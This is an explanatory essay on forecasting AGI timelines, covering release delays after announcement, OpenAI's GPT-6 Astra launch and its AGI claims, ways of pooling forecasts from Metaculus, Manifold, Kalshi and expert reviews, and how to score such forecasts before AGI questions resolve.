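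The wait between announcement and public access needs a separate forecast, and there is hardly any evidence for one. In *What will be true about the first AGI*, a market with 28 traders, the probability of a year or more between training and announcement was 50%, but that forecast does not cover the wait after the announcement. Several unrelated answers in the same market were also at exactly 50%, so some of these figures may be starting prices that nobody had moved.

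### Why the delay isn't fixed

How long release is delayed may depend on when AGI arrives. In a close race, a company might release its system quickly to keep customers from going to a rival. If AGI arrives later, a government might require months of safety checks. For now, the US review before a release is voluntary and Europe has no pre-release check, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

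Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 and be released to the public two months later, or to arrive in 2032 and be released 12 months later. The average delay is seven months. If AGI arrives in 2028, with each month equally likely, it has a 10 in 12 chance of reaching the public by the end of that year. An analyst who added the seven-month average to every arrival date would put the chance at 5 in 12.

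The delay also depends on the developer. A government project might keep its system secret for years, while a company that lives on subscriptions has reason to sell access. The first developer may not even be the first to release. Suppose one company finishes in January and holds its system back for a year, while a rival finishes in May and releases a month later. The public gets AGI in June, from the rival. With several developers, the release date is therefore the earliest of their individual release dates:

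R = min(D₁ + L₁, D₂ + L₂, …, Dₖ + Lₖ)

Danger is probably the most important influence on when a model is released, and it led companies to hold back several models in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Traders reacted only mildly. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, put the market's chance of a release by the end of September at about 78% in July and 72% in mid-August.

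OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. If Astra had met everyone's definition of AGI, its release date in the Hendrycks market would probably have been 3 September. Requiring access for everyone would have made the date later, and requiring access to the whole system would have made it later still.

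On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 with much more restricted access, according to the Brazilian site Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Google did the same with Gemini 4 Argon. How long the public waited for earlier, less dangerous models may therefore be a poor guide to how long it would wait for AGI.

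Developers never release some systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. An analyst can allow for cancellation by putting a ceiling on the release curve, just as for the chance that AGI never arrives. If there is a 10% chance that a developer never releases its AGI, that developer's curve should level off at 90% of its usual height. The public may still get a successor to a cancelled system. By November, a history professor was reporting results from GPT-6.2 Astra.

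These cases suggest forecasting the delay separately for a few combinations of arrival period and developer, with a chance of cancellation in each. The analyst can then weight the results by each combination's probability in the joint model of date and developer. With so few cases, these delays will be judgements, as a single fixed lag would be, but a fixed lag would also omit most of the relevant factors.

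### Why a company might announce early or late

Announcing AGI could attract customers, investors and staff, so a company might do it before its system meets anyone else's definition. Or it might wait, because an announcement could alert rivals and bring in regulators. For years, OpenAI also had to consider its contract with Microsoft.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and its rights to confidential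 research methods lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Those terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The panel made a premature declaration less useful to OpenAI, which could benefit under the contract only if the panel agreed.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it will now share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) gives the same terms and says that its licence, which is no longer exclusive, runs through 2032. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,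 later said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement, including 44% before 2030, date from 3 April, about three weeks before the change. The change altered OpenAI's incentives, so those prices could now be too high or too low. OpenAI lost a financial reason to declare AGI, but it can now do so without starting a contractual process or risking rejection by the panel. A consensus estimate should use newer prices if they are available.

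A company can also get much of the publicity without formally claiming AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" days before Astra's launch. Brockman then ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

### How markets treated the claims about Astra

Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

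This is a hard case for Kalshi's any-company contract, which has a strict rule on wording. OpenAI's president came close to an explicit claim at an official briefing, but presented it as his own opinion. He later posted that "we're now moving into the AGI era", whether people dated it to this model, the last one or the next, but that wording doesn't meet the rule.

Traders could apparently still bet after the briefing. The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published four days later, advertised odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. Metaculus's two timing questions were also still open in late October.

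Only some other people accepted that AGI had arrived, and not all of them were disinterested. Huang agreed that it had, but his company stood to gain. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Gary Marcus said that Astra met only one or two of the ten points on his list, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Astra had scored close to the maximum on ARC Prize's puzzle benchmark in one setup, but ARC Prize said the result was not proof of AGI.

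Financial markets hardly reacted, according to Roytburg. Economists told her that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Rates haven't risen, which is evidence that investors don't expect such growth soon, but a system could pass Metaculus's four tests, or score above 95% on the Hendrycks scale, without causing that growth.

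## How published consensus estimates are built

Several people have combined AGI forecasts into published estimates, some by using a formula and others by comparing the forecasts and making a judgement. Either way, the result depends on which forecasts they included, how much weight they gave each one and whether the forecasts were about the same event.

### Estimates without a formula

In February 2025 the forecaster Alvin Ånestrand tried to collect every prediction market and Metaculus question on when AGI will arrive. Metaculus's median for general AI was then around mid-2030. Manifold's yearly markets gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving in 2025, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. Kalshi traders gave a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025, and Polymarket traders gave 27%.

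Ånestrand didn't average these figures. He thought Manifold's definition was closest to real AGI, because the Metaculus question requires robotics and OpenAI might announce AGI as a marketing move. His own best guess was a more than 50% chance that AGI would arrive between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. He considered this a rough match for Manifold, but Manifold's prices implied only a 33% chance for all of 2026 and 2027 (47% minus 14%). He was more confident than Manifold's traders, which is easy to miss because he didn't use a formula.

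His comparison also dated quickly. By May 2026, Manifold's price for AGI before 2028 had fallen from 47% to 15%.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, first published its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* in March 2025. The review compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25% chance of having arrived. One group is Samotsvety, a forecasting team whose members have done well on Metaculus and in contests.

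| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Jan 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Jan 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | About 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The reviewer gives some weight to every group and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, although many experts expect it much later. This wording avoids the choice a formula would require between the median of the five dates, which is 2029, and their mean, which is 2032 because the superforecasters' date is so late.

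Samotsvety (2023) forecast the arrival of a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. This definition has no robotics test, although the table lists the Metaculus, superforecaster and Samotsvety forecasts under a shared definition that includes one. Samotsvety's 2029 date therefore isn't directly comparable with the other two.

80,000 Hours addresses dependence qualitatively, by listing each group's weaknesses. It notes that Metaculus users and Samotsvety's members seem unusually interested in AI, so they may share a bias towards early dates. It also warns that all three groups of forecasters built their track records on short-term events. The reviewer prefers to work from evidence about AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, discusses seven pieces of such evidence from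 that year.

### Epoch AI's staff weights

An older Epoch AI review gave explicit weights to ten forecasts, the newest from January 2023. Five came from models and five were judgements by groups or individuals. The best-known model, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain and when someone could afford it. Some of the forecasts concern AGI and others "transformative AI", which Epoch warns makes any combination of them rougher.

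Eight members of staff divided their weight among the models according to how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be right. They weighted the judgements by how well calibrated they expected each forecaster to be. Epoch then averaged the eight sets of weights:

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Computation in nature (Cotra) | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
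| Years of research without success | 28% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 16% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Rate of research insights | 3% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Simulating a whole brain | 3% | 25% | 2064 |
| Combined | | 27% | 2089 |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 17% | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 44% | 2060 |
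| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% | 2059 |
| Combined | | 57% | 2045 |

Epoch combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and the models using a linear pool. It treated each model's weight as the probability that the model's assumptions hold, which is strictly valid only if exactly one set of assumptions is true. But Cotra's model and the economic-history model could both be partly right, and all five models could be wrong.

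The weights strongly affect the combined estimate from the models. One member of staff gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. The first person's weights give a 41% chance in the 2050 column, and the second's give 16%. The judgement-based forecasts were much closer together, so their simple weighted average is between 54% and 59% with any of the eight people's weights.

Epoch also had to turn the few numbers published for each forecast into a full curve, which it did by fitting a gamma distribution. Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, had given probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted the curve to the last two and ignored the first. The resulting curve gives 24% by 2030, which is consistent with "more than 10%" by 2036 but probably far above what he meant. Epoch expected the fit to miss important parts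 of his view.

Fitting a curve distorts forecasts less when the forecasters give more detail. Atkinson wrote a program to fit and combine the Samotsvety members' curves. It gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which Atkinson reported was close to the team's own result.

The procedure does not correct for overlap between the judgements. Metaculus and Samotsvety together had 63% of the weight, although Samotsvety recruited members partly based on their Metaculus results. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the other half of the table, and Cotra appears in both halves. Epoch never merged the two halves into one figure. Doing so would have counted Cotra's model once directly and again through the people it had influenced.

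### Three methods inside one model

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast AI progress with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. In August 2026 they extended it to combine three methods of predicting one milestone, the "Automated Coder". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

One method extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Another extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The third, which the team trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

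Time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the milestone in May 2028. The full simulation also includes changes in computing power and the effect of AI on its own development.

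Each author chose his own weights for the three methods, and the model combines the results as a linear pool does. The authors then adjusted the output by judgement. For example, Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him almost the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than agreement between three separate studies would, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all run through the same simulation, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the simple version's output when he set his uplift figures.

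Their dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Metaculus's medians include the chance of a slowdown, so an analyst couldn't simply average the two even if an Automated Coder and AGI were the same milestone. Lifland was also one of Samotsvety's leaders, so pooling both groups' forecasts could count his views twice.

### Metaculus's indexes

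Metaculus has tried another way of combining questions, called an index, for subjects too vague to forecast directly. Whoever creates an index picks related questions, gives each a weight and decides whether a Yes should move the index up or down (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). The result is a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100.

The simplest way to score forecasts on such a scale is to convert each forecast p to 100 × (2p − 1) and reverse the sign if Yes is bad news. Suppose one question has a weight of 3 and a forecast of 60%, and Yes is good news. It scores 20. Another has a weight of 1 and a forecast of 30%, and Yes is bad news, so it scores 40. The index is the weighted average, (3 × 20 + 1 × 40)/4 = 25.

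The main example is the AGI Readiness Index. At a workshop in November 2024, participants had to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and say what they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. Each had ten points to spread over the proposed questions. Eight questions stood out, and two of them tied for first. One was about laws that would make AI companies follow their own safety policies and accept outside audits, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

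Because the 2030 arrival is an assumption, the index measures how prepared the world would be and does not forecast when AGI will come. New safety laws could raise the index even if no arrival forecast changed. Even if someone built an index of signs that AGI is near, a score of 25 would not convert into a date or a probability.

Workshop participants addressed dependence when choosing questions. They looked for questions that complemented each other and argued about which ones were correlated. This is also good practice for arrival forecasts, where analysts more often take whatever questions a site offers.

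### The Goodheart Labs dashboard

Goodheart Labs runs a public dashboard that combines three series from Metaculus, one from Manifold and one from Kalshi. Its combined median was 2031 in a reading from February 2026 or later. It is unclear how the dashboard weights the five series or what rule it uses to combine them. Metaculus has 60% of the weight if every series counts equally, but 33% if every site does.

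The three Metaculus series come from its questions on weakly general AI and general AI, and from *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025 the Turing test question had 175 forecasters, a median of 10 May 2029, and quartiles of 9 November 2026 and October 2033. It overlaps heavily with the general AI question, which has an adversarial Turing test as one of its four requirements.

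Manifold's *AGI When?* is also about a Turing test and refers traders to a Metaculus question for suggested criteria. So four of the five series depend at least partly on how well a machine can pass for a person. One trader objected that passing has little to do with ability, because companies train their models not to impersonate people, which could delay a pass for years.

The headline year on that Manifold page, 2036 in March 2026, is also an average rather than a median. Earlier, when it was 2031, a trader added up the yearly prices and found a 62% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, so the median was at least a year earlier than the average. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year, so the average depends on where the list of years stops.

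An undated copy of the Manifold page shows an average of 2046. Since no option is later than 2049, that average would allow at most a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. The figure may be a display error, but if a dashboard imported it automatically, the dashboard's estimate would jump by ten years.

### Recomputing the estimate

An analyst can still build a combined estimate from the same kinds of series and see how much each choice affects the result. The Manifold headline gives neither a median nor a probability for 2030, so the calculation below uses Manifold's yearly AGI markets. For Kalshi, it uses the contract on an announcement by any company. The two newest inputs are the Metaculus forecasts of 26 October 2026.

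| Series | Date read | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 26 Oct 2026 | 2027.7 | 76% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 26 Oct 2026 | 2030.9 | 42% |
| Metaculus, adversarial Turing test | Oct 2025 | 2029.4 | 54% |
| Manifold, yearly AGI markets | Apr and May 2026 | 2030.9 | 41% |
| Kalshi, any company announces AGI | 8 Jun 2026 | 2028.2 | 71% |

The medians are in decimal years, so 2027.7 is September 2027. Some of the figures depend on the assumption that the curves are straight lines between published points and have a constant yearly chance of arrival beyond them. Manifold's two prices, 15% before 2028 and 29% before 2029, imply a 16% chance of AGI in 2028 if it hasn't arrived earlier, and the calculation uses the same rate for later years. Kalshi's earliest price is already 64%, so its median assumes a constant rate from the June reading to the end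 of 2028.

The analyst has three choices to test. The first is whether to give equal weight to each series or to each site. The second is whether to use a linear pool or average the quantiles. The third is whether to keep all five series or only the two closest to a general definition of AGI, Metaculus's general AI question and Manifold's yearly markets. If she keeps only those two, the weighting schemes are equivalent because each site contributes one series.

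| Series included | Weights | Rule | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Each series equal | Linear pool | 2029.3 | 57% |
| All five | Each site equal | Linear pool | 2029.3 | 56% |
| All five | Each series equal | Quantile average | 2029.4 | 54% |
| All five | Each site equal | Quantile average | 2029.5 | 55% |
| General AI and Manifold | Half each | Linear pool | 2030.9 | 41% |
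| General AI and Manifold | Half each | Quantile average | 2030.9 | 41% |

Definitions matter most by far. Leaving out the three series on other events moves the median about a year and a half later and lowers the chance of AGI before 2030 by 13 to 16 percentage points. Changing the weights or the rule moves the median by at most about two months and the chance by at most about three points.

The two pooling rules give similar results here because the five curves overlap so much.

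The weights have little effect partly by luck. Cutting Metaculus's share from 60% to 33% gives more weight to both Manifold, which is below the Metaculus average for 2030, and Kalshi, which is above it, so the changes nearly cancel. The weights matter more if the Kalshi forecast comes from its contract on OpenAI alone, which is at 44% before 2030. The linear pool then gives 51% with each series weighted equally and 47% with each site weighted equally. The median with equal site weights is 2030.3, a year later than with the any-company contract.

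Sites can also disagree widely about the same event. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In October 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the chance that Kurzweil's side would be proved right at 85%. A month later, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a related market on the same test at 52%. Weighting the two sites equally gives an average of about 69%. Weighting them by their number of series on the dashboard would count Metaculus three times as much as Manifold and raise the average to 77%.

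Old forecasts have a smaller effect. Metaculus's curve for weakly general AI puts some probability on dates that had already passed by 26 October. Removing that part and rescaling the rest lowers the chance of weakly general AI before 2030 from 76% to about 67%, which lowers the equal-series pool by about two percentage points. The Turing-test forecast is a year old, but a 10-point change in it would move that pool by only two points.

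Leaving out a source can matter as much as any of this. The dashboard includes no expert survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so their chance for before 2030 can't be higher than that. Adding their forecast as a fourth source with equal weight would lower the linear pool from 56% to between 42% and 47%.

### One number or separate curves

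Someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI before 2030 has to use one probability. Picking a rule in advance keeps her from choosing whichever source suits her after seeing the forecasts. A single series is also easy to follow from month to month. As Adamczewski argued about the AI Impacts surveys, readers tend to remember one number anyway, so it may as well be made carefully.

The equal-series pool of 57% doesn't show that the five series range from 41% to 76%. The pool would also drop to 53% if Kalshi closed its contract tomorrow, even if no forecaster changed their mind.

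Separate curves are also useful because people have different questions. An investor worried about how markets will react to an announcement needs Kalshi's 71%, while a government planning for machines that can do most intellectual work would do better with the 41% from the two general definitions. The 57% isn't the probability of either event. So it seems best to publish one combined curve for each event, alongside the forecasts that went into it and their weights and dates. Where two sites forecast the same event, as with Kurzweil's bet, the forecasts differ because of different expectations rather than different definitions, so averaging them is reasonable.

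## Testing combined forecasts before AGI questions resolve

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2031, but an analyst can use shorter-term AI questions that have already resolved to check the sources behind a combined estimate. The value of that check depends on how many separate events the questions cover.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

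| Forecast | Brier, if No | Brier, if Yes | Logarithmic, if No | Logarithmic, if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.073 | 0.533 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score, but the 0.1% forecast gets a much worse logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better for comparing a forecaster who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next few years with one who gives it 9%. Its drawback is that a single careless forecast of 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens, which makes any average that includes it minus infinity too.

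Both scores are proper, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.17 if she reports 10%.

Checking calibration requires many independent events. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 100 such events a 15% chance each, usually between 8 and 22 of them will happen. With ten events, usually between zero and three will. Calibration is also not enough, since a forecaster who gives every question the long-run average is calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

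### The AGI claims that didn't come in 2025

Three sources forecast whether a company would claim AGI in 2025, and all three questions resolved No:

| Source | Question | Date read | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Feb 2025 | 27% | 0.073 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | Feb 2025 | 24% | 0.058 |
| Metaculus | A major lab claims AGI in 2025 | 19 Oct 2025 | 5% | 0.003 |

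Metaculus's forecast was made eight months later, which may explain why it seems to have won easily. A trader who thought in February that there was a 27% chance of an announcement by the end of the year, with every remaining day equally risky, would have put the chance at about 7% by 19 October without changing her mind. The same calculation turns Kalshi's 24% into about 6%. Both figures are close to the 5% that 355 forecasters gave on Metaculus, although Metaculus's question covered more companies. Within weeks the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 1%, which would have scored even better.

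The three questions are also close to being one test, because an announcement by OpenAI would presumably have resolved all of them as Yes. A fourth version, in a Metaculus tournament for bots, also resolved No. Adding it would give the analyst another score for the same event. The analyst can't use these results to rank the platforms.

The 2026 contracts have a different problem. In April, the Kalshi contract listed by Solflare implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes Brockman as saying at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Traders could apparently still bet days after he said this.

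A 15% forecast scores 0.02 if the contract resolves No and 0.72 if it resolves Yes. If the result depends on whether Brockman's remarks count as an announcement, the score will mostly measure how well traders predicted OpenAI's wording.

### Scoring questions that share an outcome

In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving linked questions less weight when it compared bots with professional forecasters. An independent question had a weight of 1. A repeated question had a weight of 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time, and so on. In a group of N logically related questions, such as several thresholds for the same number, each had a weight of:

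log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three related questions get a weight of 0.5 each, so together they count as 1.5 questions. Sixty-four questions on which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. For questions that were merely similar, staff used their judgement.

The weights changed the rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three related questions about geomagnetic storms. Another fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took this as a sign of how much luck still affects a ranking based on that many questions.

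An analyst could go further and count events instead of questions. Suppose two platforms have both forecast the same 30 questions. Twenty are about a single event, such as an OpenAI announcement with various deadlines and wordings, and the other ten are about separate events. Platform A's Brier score is better by 0.05 on each of the twenty, and platform B's is better by 0.06 on each of the ten:

| Method | Weight of the twenty linked questions | Better average score |
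|---|---|---|
| Count every question equally | 20 out of 30 | A, by 0.013 |
| Metaculus's formula | 4.2 out of 14.2 | B, by 0.028 |
| Count every event equally | 1 out of 11 | B, by 0.050 |

Linked questions should not be counted as a single event if they test different things. Predicting an announcement in December takes more knowledge than predicting one this decade, and a single score for the whole group may hide that difference. When questions differ only in wording, counting the event once seems right.

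Resampling shows how fragile a lead is. The analyst draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and notes which platform is ahead. Over thousands of draws, A leads in 91% when every question counts equally. That figure is too high because this method counts the twenty linked questions as separate evidence. She can instead treat the twenty as one cluster and each of the ten single questions as its own cluster. When she draws 11 clusters at a time, again allowing repeats, A leads in only 65% of draws. The other 35% miss the one event on which A did well.

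Metaculus resampled individual questions, giving those with higher weights a greater chance of selection. It also used a t-test, a standard check on whether an average differs from zero, and divided by the square root of the total weight instead of the number of questions. By September 2024 the total weight was at most 47. The bot with the best average score against the professionals had a 95% range from −14 to 28 on the t-test. Positive scores favour the bot, so it could have been clearly worse than the professionals. The same bot ranked 40th against other bots. Metaculus acknowledges that its weights don't capture all the links between questions.

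Scoring forecasts before every question has reached its deadline causes another error. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, each with a true chance of 20%. After a year, about two have resolved, both as Yes, because none can resolve No until the tenth year. On those two, someone who said 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25, while a perfect forecaster who said 20% has 0.64, and lower scores are better. When all 100 have resolved, the perfect forecaster has the better score, 0.16 compared with 0.25. To avoid this error, Metaculus left out every question until its scheduled date.

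Yearly AGI markets, by contrast, favour forecasters whose probabilities are too low. Suppose the true chance of AGI is 15% in each year that begins without it, and one person forecasts 15% every year while another forecasts 2%. There is a 61% chance that AGI will not have arrived after three years, and in that case the person who forecast 2% will have the better score. A run of No results is therefore poor evidence that low forecasts were right.

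### Which way the errors ran

The record of forecasts on resolved AI questions is short and not very good. About 36.5% of the AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus by March 2023 resolved Yes. Forecasting that share for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the share in advance, but it is still hard to find much skill in the community's forecasts.

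For AI capabilities, recent errors have mostly been in one direction, as Todd found, so no pooling rule could have cancelled them. The tournament that FRI ran in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, may turn out to have the same problem. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who debated long-range questions in teams and made their last updates on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median answers:

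| Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

None of these deadlines has passed. The AI experts gave a 9% probability that Bostrom will affirm AGI by the 2030 deadline, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will be strong evidence for the experts' view, because they gave it nine times the probability. If he doesn't, the result will barely favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%, a ratio of only 1.09.

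The tournament also asked when an "advanced AI" would arrive that could pass tests similar to those in Metaculus's general AI question, excluding the model car test. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. Superforecasters gave a 5% chance of it arriving before 2035. If Metaculus's October 2026 median of November 2030 proves about right, both groups' medians were far too late, and so was any average of them.

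Metaculus forecasters have also made large revisions. At the end of October 2022, their median for general AI was 2040, more than nine years later than their October 2026 median. Their median for weakly general AI was 2028 and has hardly moved. Surprising news can shift even a well-informed forecast a long way, so one big revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was carelessly made. An analyst should worry more if she can predict the direction of the next revision.

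Past forecasts of AI capabilities were too late, but forecasts of what companies will say may be too early. Traders gave OpenAI about a one-in-four chance of claiming AGI in 2025, and it did not. This is only one event, and events with a one-in-four chance usually don't happen, but it is a reason not to correct every AI forecast in the same way. Moving capability forecasts earlier might be sensible, but doing the same to announcement forecasts would have made the 2025 ones worse.

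Even the correction for capabilities is risky, because much of the error came from one surprise, the faster progress since 2024. If progress slows, an analyst who has moved all her dates earlier will have added a new error.

### From months to decades

Metaculus's 2024 post leaves open whether the best forecasters on one-year questions deserve trust on 100-year ones. Very little data exists to test this. In March 2023, only eight yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had a forecast from five years before they resolved.

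Checking base rates, avoiding overconfidence and updating on new evidence probably help with both short-range and long-range forecasts. But many short questions reward forecasters for expecting little to change in three months, and that habit could hurt their forecasts about a technology that grows quickly. Forecasters also learn from results, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that results on existential risk come slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They argue that better methods would be worth having even if the gains were limited to forecasts one to five years ahead.

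Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, while the AI experts gave 9%, although only five of them answered. An analyst will lean towards the superforecasters if they think short-term accuracy carries over, and towards the experts if they think knowledge of AI matters more. The superforecasters' track record can't settle which view is right, because they earned it on questions lasting a few months.

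### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

If an outcome is decades away, researchers can score forecasters against each other's forecasts instead of waiting for the result. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong track records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. The researchers can score these predictions within days, even on a question about the next century.

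This may reward agreement instead of truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize.

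They reply that one conscientious person can be enough. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a similar hope that if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

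The paper also has a mathematical version. A forecaster wants to be close to the truth, θ, and to the average of everyone's forecasts, f̄. She gives the first aim a weight of α and the second, which the prize controls, a weight of π. Her best forecast is then a weighted average of what she expects each to be:

f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(f̄)] / (α + π)

If a forecaster's only evidence is private and unbiased, and the same is true for everyone else, her best guess of the truth is also her best guess of the others' average. She therefore reports it honestly, however large the prize.

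That result no longer holds if everyone has also seen the same public forecast. Suppose a published forecast points to AGI in 2040, one person's private evidence points to 2032, and both are equally reliable. Her honest estimate is 2036. But she knows that the others have seen the 2040 figure and doesn't know what private evidence they have, so she moves towards 2040, and so do they. Solving the model for this case gives:

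| Weight on matching the others | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 2036.0 |
| 50% | 2037.3 |
| 90% | 2039.3 |
| 100% | 2040.0 |

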